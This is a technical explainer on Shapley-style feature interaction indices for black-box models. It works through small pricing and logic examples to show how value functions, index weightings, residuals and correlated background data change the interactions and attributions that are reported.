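# Feature interactions in black-box models: how Shapley-style interaction values are defined and where they mislead

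## What a feature interaction is, and how a prediction becomes a game

A machine-learning model takes in a set of features, such as the words of a review or the facts about a house, and returns a prediction. A feature interaction is the part of that prediction that comes from features acting together rather than from each of them alone. Suppose a model prices flats from two yes-or-no features, a sea view and a balcony. It returns $200,000 for a flat with neither, $230,000 for one with only the view, $220,000 for one with only the balcony and $300,000 for one with both. The view alone adds $30,000 and the balcony alone adds $20,000, so if the two effects simply added up, the flat with both would cost $250,000. The model's price is $50,000 higher than that, and this difference is the interaction.

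More generally, a function of two features is additive if it has the form f(x₁, x₂) = c + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂), a constant plus a separate effect for each feature. An interaction is the part of a function that no such sum can reproduce. Its size, and whether it exists, can depend on the scale of the output. If a model prices the same four flats at 100, 200, 300 and 600 thousand dollars, the interaction is 200 thousand dollars. The logarithm of the price has no interaction, because the view always doubles the price and the balcony always triples it.

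Finding an interaction between two features takes four predictions, but examples in the literature sometimes give fewer. *What Are Shapley Interactions, and Why Should You Care?*, a page from the developers of shapiq, a Python package for computing interactions, compares two otherwise similar Californian houses near the ocean. One is close to San Francisco and priced at $454,000, and the other is far from any major centre and priced at $210,000. The page attributes the difference to the interaction of longitude and latitude. That is plausible, but two prices can't establish it, because an additive function, which has no interactions, could produce both. The page gives better evidence in its breakdown of the San Francisco prediction, where longitude has a large effect of its own and latitude contributes almost only through its interaction with longitude.

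Researchers are often looking for joint effects of this kind. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of explanation methods, lists drug combinations, protein–protein interactions and language as areas where these effects are central.

Users cannot tell from a negative interaction whether two features substitute for each other or one switches the other off, as *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) points out. If either feature alone raises the output from 0 to 1 and adding the other changes nothing, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. If the first feature raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second has no effect alone but cancels the first, the interaction is 0 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −1. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026), a paper on computing these scores, still gives the usual reading that a positive interaction means synergy and a negative one means redundancy, which overlooks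 the second case.

A model and the data it is fitted to can have different interactions. A plain linear regression fitted to prices that contain the extra 50 will have no interaction, because its formula has no term for one. A decision tree that splits on the balcony only among flats with a view contains an interaction, even if the true prices are additive. Features can also be correlated without interacting. For example, most flats with a view may have a balcony even if the price doesn't depend on the combination. Measures computed from a model's outputs describe the model, which can be what one wants to check. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2020) points out that a network that rates the sentiment of a text ought to show an interaction between "not" and the "good" or "bad" that follows it, and that a network without one needs fixing.

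A score for one prediction also differs from a score for a dataset. If the model is the product x₁x₂ and the reference point is (0, 0), the interaction is 6 at the input (2, 3) and −6 at (−2, 3). In a dataset made up equally of these two inputs, the average interaction is 0, although the features interact on every row. Dataset-wide measures therefore tend to use variance. Friedman's H-statistic, the best-known example in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, takes the model's average output as two features vary and measures the fraction of its variance that the two separate averages don't explain. For single predictions, the same paper counts methods derived from the Shapley value as the largest group. These methods begin by turning the prediction into a game.

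### From a prediction to a value function

In game theory, a cooperative game consists of a set of players and a value function v, which assigns each subset of players a number for what they can achieve without the others. To explain a prediction, we treat the features as players and define v(S) as the model's output, or expected output, when only the features in the set S are available. The value is the prediction itself when all features are available and some starting value, such as the average prediction, when none are. Game theorists usually require the empty set to have value 0, which we can ensure by subtracting the starting value from every v(S).

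The players can also be training examples, as *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) notes, and v can be a model's accuracy over a whole dataset instead of one prediction, which makes the scores dataset-wide. For a single prediction, v depends on the input as well as the model, so each flat defines a new game. A game with n features has 2ⁿ subsets, each with its own value, which means 8 values for three features and more than a million for twenty.

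A trained model cannot run on part of an input. A formula in two variables needs a number for each, so finding the value of the view alone means putting some number in the balcony's place. There are three common ways to choose that number.

Baseline filling sets each absent feature to a fixed reference value. Depending on the model, Dhamdhere and colleagues use a word outside the vocabulary, a vector of zeros in place of a word's numerical code, or the feature's average over the training data.

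Marginal filling draws values for the absent features from a background distribution, usually a sample of the data, and averages the model's outputs. The draws ignore the values of the available features. *TT-FSI* (2026) treats this average as the typical meaning of v(S) in machine learning. The survey *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) describes KernelSHAP, a popular sampling method, as replacing absent features with reference or background values.

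Conditional filling draws values for the absent features from their distribution given the available ones, so v(S) is the expected prediction over inputs with the same values for the features in S.

If half of all flats have a balcony but nine in ten of those with a view do, the view alone is worth 230 against a baseline of "no balcony", 265 under marginal filling and 293 under conditional filling. The interaction can change with the filling too. Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023) mention another option in *SHAP-IQ*, which is to retrain the model on each smaller set of features. This avoids invented inputs, but it explains a family of models rather than the one in question. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) assumes that v has already been chosen, as most work on interaction scores does. Two explanations of the same prediction can therefore disagree because they use different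 choices of v, even if they score interactions in the same way.

### The Shapley value and its four axioms

Lloyd Shapley proposed his way of dividing a game's total among the players in 1953. Put the features in some order, add them one at a time, and credit each with the change in v at the moment it enters. The Shapley value is a feature's average credit over all possible orders. In the two-feature flat, the view earns 30 if it enters first and 80 if it enters after the balcony, so its Shapley value is 55. The balcony earns 20 or 70, which gives 45. As a formula, for feature i among n features,

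φ(i) = Σ [t! (n − t − 1)! / n!] · [v(T ∪ i) − v(T)],

where the sum runs over every set T without i, and t is the size of T. The factor in front is the share of orders in which exactly the features in T come before i.

Much of the method's appeal comes from a uniqueness theorem. The Shapley value is the only rule for scoring single features that satisfies these four axioms:

- Linearity: if one game is the sum of two others, each feature's score is the sum of its scores in those two, and multiplying v by a constant multiplies every score by it.
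- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set containing neither of them receive the same score.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes v receives 0.
- Efficiency: the scores add up to the prediction minus the value with no features available.

Some texts list only three axioms. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* gives Shapley's own version, in which efficiency also covers the dummy case. It requires that the scores in any group containing every player who affects the game add up to the group's worth. Adding an irrelevant player to such a group doesn't change its worth, so that player's score must be 0.

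For the flat, 55 and 45 add up to 100, the amount by which the prediction exceeds the starting value. But each number includes half of the interaction, and a reader can't tell that from the two numbers alone. In *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, Grabisch and Roubens (1999) made this complaint about values in general, objecting that an average of added worth does not explain why a player's value is large.

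### Discrete derivatives and Möbius coefficients

To separate out the interaction one goes back to the four-term comparison from the first example. For a pair of features i and j, and a set T of other features already available (the context), the discrete derivative is

v(T with both) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T).

*Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) describes the interaction between two features, i and j, as a signed sum over the four ways to include or leave out the two. This sum equals how much j adds when i is present minus how much j adds when i is absent. A positive result means that j adds more when i is present, with the other features held fixed.

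The Möbius coefficient m(S), which game theorists also call the Harsanyi dividend, is the part of v that appears only when all of S is present. The coefficient of the empty set is the starting value, v(∅), and every other coefficient m(S) is v(S) minus the coefficients of all smaller sets inside S. Adding the coefficients of all subsets of S, including S itself, gives back v(S), so the coefficients contain the same information as v.

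Suppose the pricing model now has a third feature, whether the flat is on the top floor, and the baseline for all three features is "no". Its eight outputs, in thousands of dollars, are the eight values of v.

| Available features S | v(S) | m(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 200 | 200 |
| view | 230 | 30 |
| balcony | 220 | 20 |
| top floor | 220 | 20 |
| view, balcony | 300 | 50 |
| view, top floor | 270 | 20 |
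| balcony, top floor | 240 | 0 |
| all three | 310 | −30 |

The last coefficient, the three-way term, is 310 minus 340, the sum of the entries above it in the right-hand column. It is −30 because the separate effects and the pairs together exceed the price of the full flat by 30.

For the view and the balcony with nothing else available, the discrete derivative is 300 − 230 − 220 + 200 = 50, the same as the Möbius coefficient. For every set S, the coefficient m(S) is the discrete derivative in the empty context. On the top floor, the derivative for the view and the balcony is 310 − 270 − 240 + 220 = 20. They still reinforce each other there, but by less, and the change from 50 to 20, which is −30, is the three-way coefficient. The other two pairs change by the same amount. Adding a balcony takes the derivative for the view and the top floor from 20 to −10, and adding a view takes the derivative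 for the balcony and the top floor from 0 to −30.

Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal, in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*, give the general rule that the discrete derivative of S in context T is the sum of the Möbius coefficients of all sets formed by joining S with a subset of T. They also warn that a three-way derivative of 0 means only that the three features have no simultaneous interaction in that context. Pairs among them may still interact strongly.

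Shapley values divide each coefficient m(S) equally among the members of S. The view's Shapley value is its own 30, plus half of 50, half of 20 and a third of −30, which comes to 55. The balcony's is 35 and the top floor's is 20, and the three add up to 110, the rise from 200 to 310.

### Averaging over contexts

With two features, a pair has only one context, the empty one. Any index that averages discrete derivatives then has a single term to average, so the standard pairwise indices all return 50 for the first flat. With three or more features, a pair has several contexts, and whoever defines the index must decide how much weight each one gets. Grabisch and Roubens thought it obvious that an index must include all of them, since two players who gain nothing from each other alone may gain something when other players are present.

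The table below gives the results for the larger flat under the weights of four published indices. Each bracket gives the weight of the context without the third feature, then the weight of the context with it.

| Pair | Third feature absent | Third feature present | Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices (1/2, 1/2) | Shapley–Taylor index (2/3, 1/3) | Chaining index (1/3, 2/3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
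| view, balcony | 50 | 20 | 35 | 40 | 30 |
| view, top floor | 20 | −10 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| balcony, top floor | 0 | −30 | −15 | −10 | −20 |

The interaction between the view and the top floor is 5, 10 or 0, depending on the index, and none of these values equals the interaction in either context. All four indices use the same eight values of v and differ only in whether they assign a half, a third or two thirds of the three-way interaction of −30 to each pair.

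Dhamdhere and colleagues describe two of the indices using random orders of the features, which explains the weights. For the Shapley interaction index, the pair is shuffled as a single block with the remaining features, and the context is every feature that comes before the block. If there is only one other feature, it comes before the block half the time. For the Shapley–Taylor index, all the features are shuffled separately, and the context is every feature that comes before both members of the pair. A single other feature comes before both in one order out of three. Both procedures are natural extensions of Shapley's random orders, and it is hard to see a purely mathematical reason to prefer one.

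The first of these pairwise indices is older than its name. In 1972 Guillermo Owen introduced the multilinear extension of a game, a polynomial that lets each player be partly present. For the flat it is

200 + 30x + 20y + 20z + 50xy + 20xz − 30xyz,

where x, y and z run from 0 to 1 and stand for the view, the balcony and the top floor. Setting each variable to 0 or 1 gives back the eight values of v. The Shapley value of the view is the average of the derivative with respect to x along the diagonal, where all three variables are equal and rise together from 0 to 1. Differentiate by x and by y and the result is 50 − 30z, whose average along the diagonal is 35, the Shapley interaction index of that pair. The Banzhaf index, which weights all contexts equally, is the same expression at the midpoint, z = 1/2. With three features the expression is a straight line in z, so its average and its midpoint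 coincide. With four features it can curve, and the two indices separate: the four contexts of a pair then carry weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3 in the one and 1/4 each in the other.

Owen had already considered interaction in cooperative game theory when Grabisch and Roubens wrote that they knew of no earlier work on it in that field. Fujimoto and colleagues found the pairwise index in Owen's 1972 paper. They note that Murofushi and Soneda rediscovered it some twenty years later, and that Grabisch then extended it to larger sets. In 1999, Grabisch and Roubens added a set of axioms that single out the index.

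### Why the four axioms no longer suffice

Anyone explaining a prediction also has to choose the order of explanation, k, which is the size of the largest feature set that receives its own score. At k = 1, only single features receive scores; at k = 2, pairs do as well. With ten features, there are 10 scores at k = 1, 55 at k = 2, 175 at k = 3, and 1,023 at k = 10, where every non-empty set has one. The choice of k depends partly on how many scores a reader can take in.

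The four axioms extend to higher orders without much trouble. Efficiency, for instance, now requires the scores of all sets up to size k to add up to the prediction minus the starting value. But the axioms no longer determine a unique set of scores, as the two-feature flat shows. It has separate effects of 30 and 20 and an interaction of 50. One rule gives the whole 50 to the pair, so the scores are 30, 20 and 50. Another gives half of it to the pair and splits the rest equally between the two features, so the scores are 42.5, 32.5 and 25. A third gives the pair nothing, so the scores are 55, 45 and 0. The scores add up to 100 in each case, and all three rules, along with every rule in between, satisfy linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency when applied to every two-feature game. The problem cannot arise at k = 1, because there is no pair score and symmetry forces the 50 to be split equally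 between the features.

Another reason the standard indices agree on 50 here is that their weights over contexts add up to 1. The linearity, symmetry and dummy axioms do not require this. Fumagalli and colleagues recall from earlier theory that they only require an index to be a weighted sum of discrete derivatives, with weights that depend on the sizes of the sets.

Every published index therefore adds a requirement. Grabisch and Roubens use a recursive axiom, which defines a pair's score as one feature's value with the other always present minus its value with the other always absent. For the flat, this gives 80 − 30 = 50. But their single-feature scores remain the Shapley values, 55 and 45, which already add up to 100, so the three scores total 150 and efficiency fails at order two. Dhamdhere and colleagues keep efficiency and add a rule about which scores may receive interactions among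 more than k features. Tsai and colleagues consider both additions less natural than the original four axioms and instead require the scores to fit v as closely as possible. This is also an added requirement, and a reader who does not care about overall fit need not accept it.

In 2023, Fumagalli and colleagues called finding a unique interaction index an open research question. Three years later, *How do features act in an individual prediction?* still lists the Shapley interaction index, the Shapley–Taylor index, Faith-Shap and n-Shapley values.

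## Three models with the same Shapley values and different interactions

Shapley values split every interaction equally among the features involved, so models that combine their features in opposite ways can have the same scores. This can happen with only two yes-or-no features. Suppose one model returns 1 only if both features are present (AND), another returns 1 if at least one is present (OR), and a third adds 1/2 for each feature present.

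| Available features | AND | Additive | OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| first | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| second | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Pair interaction | 1 | 0 | −1 |

In the AND model, a feature adds 0 if it enters first and 1 if it enters second. The reverse is true in the OR model, so each feature's Shapley value is the average, 1/2, in both models. The pair interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for AND. It is −1 for OR, which is the earlier case of two features that substitute for each other.

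A reader who sees only the two Shapley values can't work out how the output would change if one feature were missing. It would fall to 0 in the AND model, fall to 1/2 in the additive model and stay at 1 in the OR model. More generally, if the output is 0 with neither feature, c with either one alone and 1 with both, each Shapley value is 1/2 for any c, while the interaction is 1 − 2c, which can be any number.

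With more features, Shapley values leave more of the game undetermined. Once the starting value is fixed at 0, a game with n features has 2ⁿ − 1 free values and only n Shapley values, so with ten features 1,013 dimensions remain undetermined. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) uses a formula for how higher-order effects pass into lower-order scores to reach the same conclusion, that individual Shapley values cannot show whether a model consists of separate effects or complex interactions. If we already know that the model is additive, we can read the scores as the features' separate effects.

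### The same problem with three features

*Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) compares two functions of numerical features, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and x₁ + 2x₂x₃, at the input (1, 1, 1), where both return 3. The features are independent with mean 0, so marginal and conditional filling give the same game. The last column adds a third function, 3x₁x₂x₃, which also returns 3.

| Available features | x₁ + x₂ + x₃ | x₁ + 2x₂x₃ | 3x₁x₂x₃ |
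|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x₃ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁, x₂ | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| x₁, x₃ | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| x₂, x₃ | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| all three | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The middle function's value for the empty set is the average of x₁ + 2x₂x₃ over the data. It depends on the independence assumption because x₂x₃ averages 0 only if x₂ and x₃ are uncorrelated. In this function, x₁ always adds 1. x₂ adds 2 if x₃ is already in the coalition and 0 if it isn't, which averages to 1, and the same goes for x₃. All three functions therefore have the Shapley values 1, 1 and 1. But raising x₂ from 1 to 2 raises the output by 1 in the first function, by 2 in the second and by 3 in the third.

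The third function is an example of an earlier result by the same group. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) showed that if a model multiplies d independent features, each with mean 0, every feature's Shapley value is the prediction divided by d, even if one feature has the value 100 and another 0.01.

### What a Shapley residual measures

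*Shapley Residuals* proposes attaching a warning, called a residual, to each Shapley value. It treats every set of features as a corner of a square, a cube or a higher-dimensional cube. Each edge joins two sets that differ by one feature and is labelled with the change in v when that feature is added. To calculate the residual of feature i, the method keeps the changes on the edges where i is added and puts 0 on all the others. If the game is additive, these numbers are the edge changes of a game in which i always adds the same amount and the other features add nothing. If i interacts with other features, no game has exactly these edge changes, so the method uses the game vᵢ whose edge changes are closest in squared error. Stern and Tettenhorst had proved that the value of vᵢ for the full set of features is the Shapley value of i. The residual is the difference, on each edge, between the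 original numbers and the edge changes of vᵢ.

For the first feature of the AND model, the best-fitting game has a value of 1/4 when only the first feature is present, −1/4 when only the second is present, and 1/2 when both are.

| Edge | Change due to the first feature | Change in the best-fitting game | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| none → first | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| second → both | 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
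| none → second | 0 | −1/4 | 1/4 |
| first → both | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 |

For the AND model, the length of the residual (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is 1/2. For the OR model, all four entries change sign, so the length is again 1/2. In any two-feature game, the length is half the absolute value of the pair interaction. It therefore distinguishes the additive model from the other two, but not AND from OR, whose interactions have opposite signs. In their experiments, Kumar and colleagues divide this length by the length of the vector of edge changes, and that ratio is also the same for AND and OR.

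Residuals are better for locating interactions. In x₁ + 2x₂x₃, x₁ is the only feature with a residual of 0, so it acts alone. The residual of a set is the sum of its members' residuals. For x₂ and x₃ together, that sum is 0, so they interact only with each other. In 3x₁x₂x₃, no single feature or pair has a residual of 0.

Under marginal filling, a non-zero residual proves that the model contains an interaction, but a residual of 0 doesn't prove that it contains none. At an input with x₂ = 0, for example, the term 2x₂x₃ contributes nothing to any value in the game, so the residuals vanish even though the term is still in the model. Under conditional filling, the residuals also depend on correlations in the data. A formula in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) implies that the effects of the interaction and the correlations can cancel.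 For x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂ at (1, 1), with standard normal features and a correlation of 1/2, the four values of the game are 1, 2.5, 2.5 and 4, which are additive, so the residual is 0 despite the interaction.

Kumar and colleagues motivate the method with a contrived rule that admits an applicant if g + d − 2gd is above 0, where g is −1 for men and 1 for everyone else, and d is 1 or −1 for two departments. A woman applying to the department with d = 1 gets 0 and is rejected. If both features average 0, each is worth 1 alone and the two together are worth 0, so both Shapley values are 0. A man applying to the same department would get 2 and be admitted, so gender decides the outcome even though its Shapley value is 0. The pair interaction is −2, and both residuals have length 1.

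The same thing happened in a model they trained. Using a public dataset of 20,560 records, they fitted a decision tree of depth 3 that uses the light level and the hour to predict whether an office was occupied. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.991 on held-out data (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). Among 1,000 test records, they found a cluster where light had a Shapley value near 0 and a large residual. The average prediction is 0.24. For one record in the cluster, with a light level of 320 at hour 10, knowing only the light level raises the prediction to 0.40, knowing only the hour gives 0.25, and knowing both gives 0.01. Light therefore adds 0.16 if it enters first and −0.24 if it enters second, so its Shapley value is −0.04. The hour's Shapley value is −0.19, although knowing the hour alone barely changes the prediction. The paper's text gives the final prediction as 0.25, but the changes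 in its diagram add up only if the final prediction is 0.01.

This is one tree with two features, chosen so that the whole game fits in a small diagram, but it shows that the cancellation occurs in a fitted model and not just in formulas written to produce it. Kumar and colleagues did not test whether people make better decisions with residuals, and they warn that residuals may be as hard to interpret as Shapley values. Computing exact residuals also requires every value in the game, which becomes impractical beyond 20 to 30 features. For this reason, *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) uses a pairwise Shapley–Taylor index for language models instead of exact residuals.

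### Why there is no unique additive explanation

A list of single-feature scores is an additive explanation, meaning that the reader is supposed to add the scores up. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, by Tan, Hooker and colleagues, restates an older result that a non-additive function has no unique additive explanation. The function itself doesn't determine how the scores should account for interactions. The paper distinguishes three options. A main effect leaves out every interaction, a total effect counts each interaction in full for every feature involved, and a distributed effect, such as the Shapley value, splits each interaction among the features involved.

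Measured from the baseline, both features have a main effect of 0 and a total effect of 1 in the AND model, and a main effect of 1 and a total effect of 0 in the OR model. Each feature's Shapley value is 1/2 in both models, so the Shapley value is the only one of these three measures that fails to distinguish them. With two features, reporting the main and total effects together would reveal the interaction, which is the difference between them.

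That remedy fails when one averages over a dataset. Tan and colleagues trained a neural network on a synthetic function that includes the product x₁x₂, with all features spread evenly between −1 and 1. The product averages to 0 for any fixed x₁, so the main and total effects of x₁ are the same curve. The explanation methods they tried also gave curves for x₁ and x₂ that looked the same as the main effects. When an interaction did not average to 0, the methods divided it slightly differently, and Tan and colleagues concluded that all the divisions were valid.

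*A comparison of methods for interpreting random forest models of genetic association* (Orlenko and Moore, 2021) used simulated data to compare three ways of ranking genetic variants: mean SHAP values, random forests' built-in importance scores, and permutation importance, which measures how much accuracy drops when one feature's values are shuffled. In simulations with 1,000 people, half of them ill, and interactions between pairs of variants, permutation importance ranked the right variant first in 91% of datasets, SHAP in 82% and the built-in scores in 42%. With three-way interactions, the figures were 79%, 68% and 18%.

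In the study's real data on Alzheimer's disease and glaucoma, the methods agreed on variants with large separate effects and disagreed on interacting ones. Tan and colleagues mistakenly attribute this finding to the simulations. In the Alzheimer's data, all three methods ranked a variant linked to the ApoE gene first. For second and third place, permutation importance chose the two members of the strongest interacting pair, SHAP chose the members of the second strongest, and the built-in scores chose two variants that don't interact strongly with each other. The models were weak, with balanced accuracies of 62.6% and 60% where guessing gives 50%, so some of the disagreement may be noise. The three methods also measure different things, so they could disagree even about an additive model.

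### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a broader negative result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, covering every method that is complete and linear. They call a method complete if it is efficient, with the average prediction over the background distribution as the starting value. They call it linear if, when a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP with marginal filling meets both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's slopes along a path from a reference input.

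Suppose a user wants to know how the output changes when one feature moves slightly from its current value, and has two candidate answers, such as "it rises" and "it falls". The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously in a neighbourhood of that value, and that part of the background distribution lies outside the neighbourhood. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes functions that behave in any given way inside the neighbourhood and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition. Under these assumptions, for any test based only on the scores, the worst-case probabilities of recognising "rises" and of recognising "falls" add up to at most 1, a total that flipping a coin also achieves.

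A single feature is enough to show why. Suppose its current value is 0, the background consists of the values −1 and 1 in equal parts, and three models all return 0 at 0 and −1 at both background values. As the feature increases through 0, the first model's output rises, the second's falls and the third's stays flat. Completeness alone fixes the score at 0 − (−1) = 1 in all three. The general proof works the same way, by changing the model far from the input until the score has the desired value. If the model has other features, their effects are added to its output, and by linearity they don't change this feature's score.

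None of these models contains an interaction. AND and OR have the same Shapley values because averaging over contexts loses information. In the theorem's examples, the information is already missing from the value function, which includes the model's output at the input and its average outputs over the background, but not how the output changes near the input. Adding a score for every pair would not help, since every score would be 0.

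The theorem applies to any question about behaviour near an input. Bilodeau and colleagues single out recourse (should an applicant raise or lower a feature to get a better result?) and spurious features (does the output respond to a watermark on an X-ray?). Because the theorem concerns the worst case, they also tested typical cases, training ten networks on each of eight datasets and checking both questions on 20 examples per network. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing almost everywhere. Simpler methods based on behaviour close to the input, such as the gradient, sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, every method was close to guessing, so the image results don't show a weakness specific to SHAP.

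Users can still answer some questions about a model despite the theorem. The gradient shows whether the output responds to sufficiently small changes. If the model is known to be linear, complete and linear methods recover its behaviour exactly. A user can also query the model directly. For ten features and a model whose output cannot change faster than its inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect a response with over 90% probability and no false alarms. The theorem's assumptions exclude yes-or-no features, such as those in AND and OR. The researchers expect a similar result for conditional filling but have not proved one.

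*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns rankings instead of local behaviour. It argues that for a model trained on strongly correlated features, no ranking can be faithful to the model, stable when the model is retrained, and complete all at once. The paper also lists an earlier proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. If this refers to the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, it misstates the result, which is about methods that have both properties.

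### Were Shapley values ever meant to show structure?

One can argue that this is not a defect, because Shapley designed the value to divide a total among players, not to describe how they interact. In the AND game neither player achieves anything alone, while in the OR game either player is enough. The two players are interchangeable in both games, so equal shares are the right division, and symmetry and efficiency alone require it. Different games can therefore have the same Shapley values, just as different datasets can have the same mean.

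This is correct about how to divide the total for AND and OR, where the features are symmetric. It is weaker for games without that symmetry, where the result also depends on the linearity axiom. Kumar and colleagues (2020) quote a game theory textbook that calls linearity "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than the other axioms. They describe a rule that drops linearity and divides the total equally among all features that have any effect. For the two-feature flat, that rule would give the view and the balcony 50 each instead of 55 and 45.

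The larger difficulty is that features, unlike players in a game, don't receive the shares that Shapley values assign them. People use the scores to make decisions, and those decisions usually depend on what would happen if a feature were different. Kumar and colleagues cite a study of data scientists in which many participants misunderstood SHAP but still used it to judge whether a model was ready for deployment. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials by Liu and colleagues, who interpreted Shapley values close to zero as identifying eligibility criteria "that had no effect on the hazard ratio of the overall survival". That conclusion may be right, but a score near zero does not establish it, as the admissions rule shows.

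So the defence works only for someone who gives up these uses. The trial designers could still say that a criterion's contribution, averaged over all orders of adding the criteria, was close to zero. To find out whether dropping the criterion changes the hazard ratio, they would have to drop it from the full set and recompute the ratio, a single comparison that doesn't require Shapley values.

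## Two correlated features: the interaction changes with the background data

With only two features, every standard index gives the same interaction, v(both) − v(first) − v(second) + v(none). If two explanations of the same prediction give different interactions, they must use different versions of v, which usually differ in how they fill in absent features.

Suppose x₁ and x₂ each take the values 1 and −1 equally often, and their correlation is ρ. They are equal in a fraction (1 + ρ)/2 of the rows, so when ρ = 0.8, the rows (1, 1) and (−1, −1) make up 90% of the data. The model is f = x₁x₂, and we want to explain its output of 1 at the input (1, 1).

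### One product, six fillings

Marginal filling has two versions, which differ when more than one feature is absent. Whole-row filling copies all the absent values from one row of the data, which keeps the correlation between them. Separate draws take each absent value from a different row, which removes the correlation. When both features are absent, the product therefore averages ρ under whole-row filling and 0 under separate draws. When only x₁ is known, both versions replace x₂ with values that average 0, whereas conditional filling uses only the rows with x₁ = 1, where x₂ averages ρ.

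| Filling | v(none) | v(x₁) | v(x₂) | v(both) | Interaction | At ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal, whole rows | ρ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 + ρ | 1.8 |
| Marginal, separate draws | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Conditional | ρ | ρ | ρ | 1 | 1 − ρ | 0.2 |
| Baseline (−1, −1) | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Baseline (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The three baseline results follow from an identity. For an input (x₁, x₂) and a baseline (b₁, b₂), the interaction in the product is

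x₁x₂ − x₁b₂ − b₁x₂ + b₁b₂ = (x₁ − b₁)(x₂ − b₂).

The interaction is 0 whenever the baseline matches the input in either feature, because replacing that feature with its baseline value then changes nothing. The baseline (0, 0) is the average of the data, which is a common default, but no row of the data resembles it.

Marginal filling averages the same identity over the background. Of the four possible rows, only (−1, −1) differs from the input in both features, and it contributes 4. It makes up (1 + ρ)/4 of the real rows and 1/4 of the separately drawn pairs, so the interaction is 1 + ρ with real rows and 1 with separately drawn pairs. For features with means μ₁ and μ₂, whole-row filling gives (x₁ − μ₁)(x₂ − μ₂) plus the covariance of the two features. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* gives this formula without the covariance, which is correct for the paper's benchmark,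 where the two features in an interacting pair are never correlated with each other, but not in general.

The interaction also depends on the features' means. If each feature equals 1 in three quarters of the background data, its mean is 0.5, and drawing the features separately gives an interaction of 0.25 instead of 1 for the same model and input.

Whole-row and conditional filling can give the same Shapley values even when they disagree about the interaction. Both start from ρ and end at 1, and the two features are interchangeable, so each feature's Shapley value is (1 − ρ)/2. At ρ = 0.8, each feature gets 0.1 under both methods, but the interaction is 1.8 under one and 0.2 under the other. This is a counterexample to the claim in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that marginal and conditional filling yield different Shapley values whenever the features are dependent.

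You can't always tell from a method's definition which filling its software uses. In their 2020 paper, Kumar and colleagues compared the definitions of several methods with their algorithms. KernelSHAP is defined with conditional expectations, but its algorithm draws the absent features jointly from the background, regardless of the known features' values, which is whole-row filling. Quantitative Input Influence, an earlier method, draws each absent feature separately. For the pair in the product, KernelSHAP's definition gives an interaction of 1 − ρ, its algorithm gives 1 + ρ, and Quantitative Input Influence gives 1.

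### An additive model that appears to interact

Now let the model add the features instead, f = x₁ + x₂. By definition it has no interaction, and every baseline and both versions of marginal filling return 0. Under conditional filling, learning that x₁ is 1 also raises the expected value of x₂ to ρ. Each feature alone is then worth 1 + ρ, both together are worth 2, and neither is worth 0, so the interaction is

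2 − 2(1 + ρ) + 0 = −2ρ.

At the input (−1, −1) it is +2ρ, and at the two mixed inputs it is 0. An average over the dataset would therefore be 0 and hide the effect.

Conditional filling gives the model f = x₁ an interaction of −ρ at (1, 1) and gives x₂ a Shapley value of ρ/2, even though the model ignores x₂. Each term of the sum x₁ + x₂ contributes −ρ in the same way, which produces the −2ρ. This value correctly measures overlap, since either feature already reveals part of what the other would add, but the overlap comes from the data and not from the model's formula.

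Correlation can even reverse the sign of a real interaction. In *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection*, Enouen and Liu (2022) consider the product x₁x₂ when the two features are always equal and spread evenly between −1 and 1. Either feature alone determines the model's output, x₁², and the average output is 1/3. The conditional pair term is therefore x₁² − x₁² − x₁² + 1/3, or 1/3 − x₁². Since x₁ = x₂, this term is −x₁x₂ apart from the constant, the opposite of what the model computes. Whole-row filling instead gives x₁x₂ + 1/3. Enouen and Liu were building networks whose pair terms people can read as plots, and a plot of the conditional term would slope the wrong way. They note that real data are rarely so extreme, but expect milder versions of the problem.

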